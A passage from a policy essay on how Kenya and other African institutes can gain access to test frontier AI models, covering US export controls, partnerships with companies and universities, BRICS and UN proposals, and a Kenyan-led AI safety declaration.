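Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Under the deal that lifted the controls, Mythos 5 was to remain with approved US organisations. Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

The order would have forced an African team in the middle of testing Fable 5 to stop, even with a written contract with Anthropic. Posting the team to an American institute would not have avoided this, because the order covered foreigners wherever they worked. An African institute that wants to test a closed American model therefore needs permission from the company and, at least in a crisis, from the US government. It should include some open models in every important test so that the work can continue if it loses either permission.

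It is unclear whether a foreign institute can benefit from the American arrangements. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. A close ally may have its own arrangement with a developer, but nothing the US government has published promises early access to Kenya or any other member of the network.

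People in Africa can still benefit indirectly. If American testers find a dangerous fault and the company fixes it before release, the model becomes safer in Nairobi too. CAISI's agreements are partly meant to encourage such improvements. But African testers learn little if they never hear about the fault, and tests for American national security are unlikely to include patient records in Kiswahili.

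The United States has also influenced the network's shared methods, as the network's July guidance builds mainly on a draft by NIST. Having this guidance saves a small institute a great deal of work. But if Kenya wants future guidance to cover mixed Swahili and English, for example, it will have to propose the text itself.

### Agreements with companies and universities

Kenya has also looked for partners outside the network. Its agreement with Anthropic is the most relevant to testing because it explicitly covers AI safety and evaluation. Its other recent contacts have had different purposes.

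In June 2026 President William Ruto said that Kenya was discussing an OpenAI Academy in Nairobi, which would be the first in Eastern Africa. *Kenya in Talks With OpenAI to Bring First OpenAI Academy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the two sides had not signed anything. An academy could teach useful skills, but learning to use ChatGPT at work does not teach people to look for its faults. Kenya could ask for a course on testing and for model access that continues after the course ends.

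Kenyan officials met the US embassy and an American business delegation in Nairobi soon after the export controls ended. *Kenya Meets US Embassy and AmCham Delegation on AI Cooperation* (Whitehead, 2026) describes talks about AI cooperation and closer alignment on data governance. Such meetings would be a good occasion to ask whether a future American order could exempt foreign public testers. A single exemption for institutes in the network would be easier to negotiate than one for each country.

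In September Kenya signed a five-year framework with a working group at Stanford University's Hoover Institution to apply data and AI to public policy, starting with monitoring of the El Niño weather pattern (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Five-Year AI and Data Pact With Stanford's Hoover Institution*). The framework is not about AI safety, but its length is encouraging. Kenya can evidently get a foreign partner to commit for the kind of term that Adan and colleagues want for testing.

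### BRICS, the UN and a new declaration

The international evaluation body that Ramaphosa proposed to the BRICS summit in September could widen African participation. South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia belong to BRICS, whereas the network has one African member. China also belongs to BRICS, so the body might put African testers in contact with a developer country other than the United States.

Ramaphosa's proposal leaves the members to negotiate later who would host the body, how to pay its staff and how to persuade Chinese companies to accept outside tests. The body would have no right to test closed American models. No design appears to have followed the speech. The three African members could begin with something smaller, such as a shared test of open Chinese models in Amharic, Arabic and isiZulu.

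Cooperation among poorer countries would also be a good way to address the problem with automated judges. Adan and colleagues note that the judges in the agent test were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and that no Indian institute took part. Indian and Kenyan teams could mark records from the same tasks, compare the judges' mistakes and publish the examples for others to use. They would need annotators and a modest computing budget, but no access to an unreleased model. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI might help them find partners.

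The UN reaches more countries than any of these groups and includes every African state. Its scientific panel already gathers evidence on AI in African clinics. At the UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, participants in the safety session discussed compatible national rules. Such rules might eventually let one country's regulator accept another's test results, but they would not give testers models or computers. A small UN fund for translating and checking safety tests would be more useful in the short term to countries outside the network.

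Kenya is working on a declaration about AI safety with countries including Australia and the United Kingdom. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* reports that the initiative grew out of talks between Ruto and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and focuses particularly on protecting children. Australia, the United Kingdom and France all belong to the network and have run models in its joint tests. Kenya could ask them to add a joint test of how chatbots treat children who write in Kiswahili. Kenyan testers would choose the questions, decide what counts as a failure and run the models themselves.
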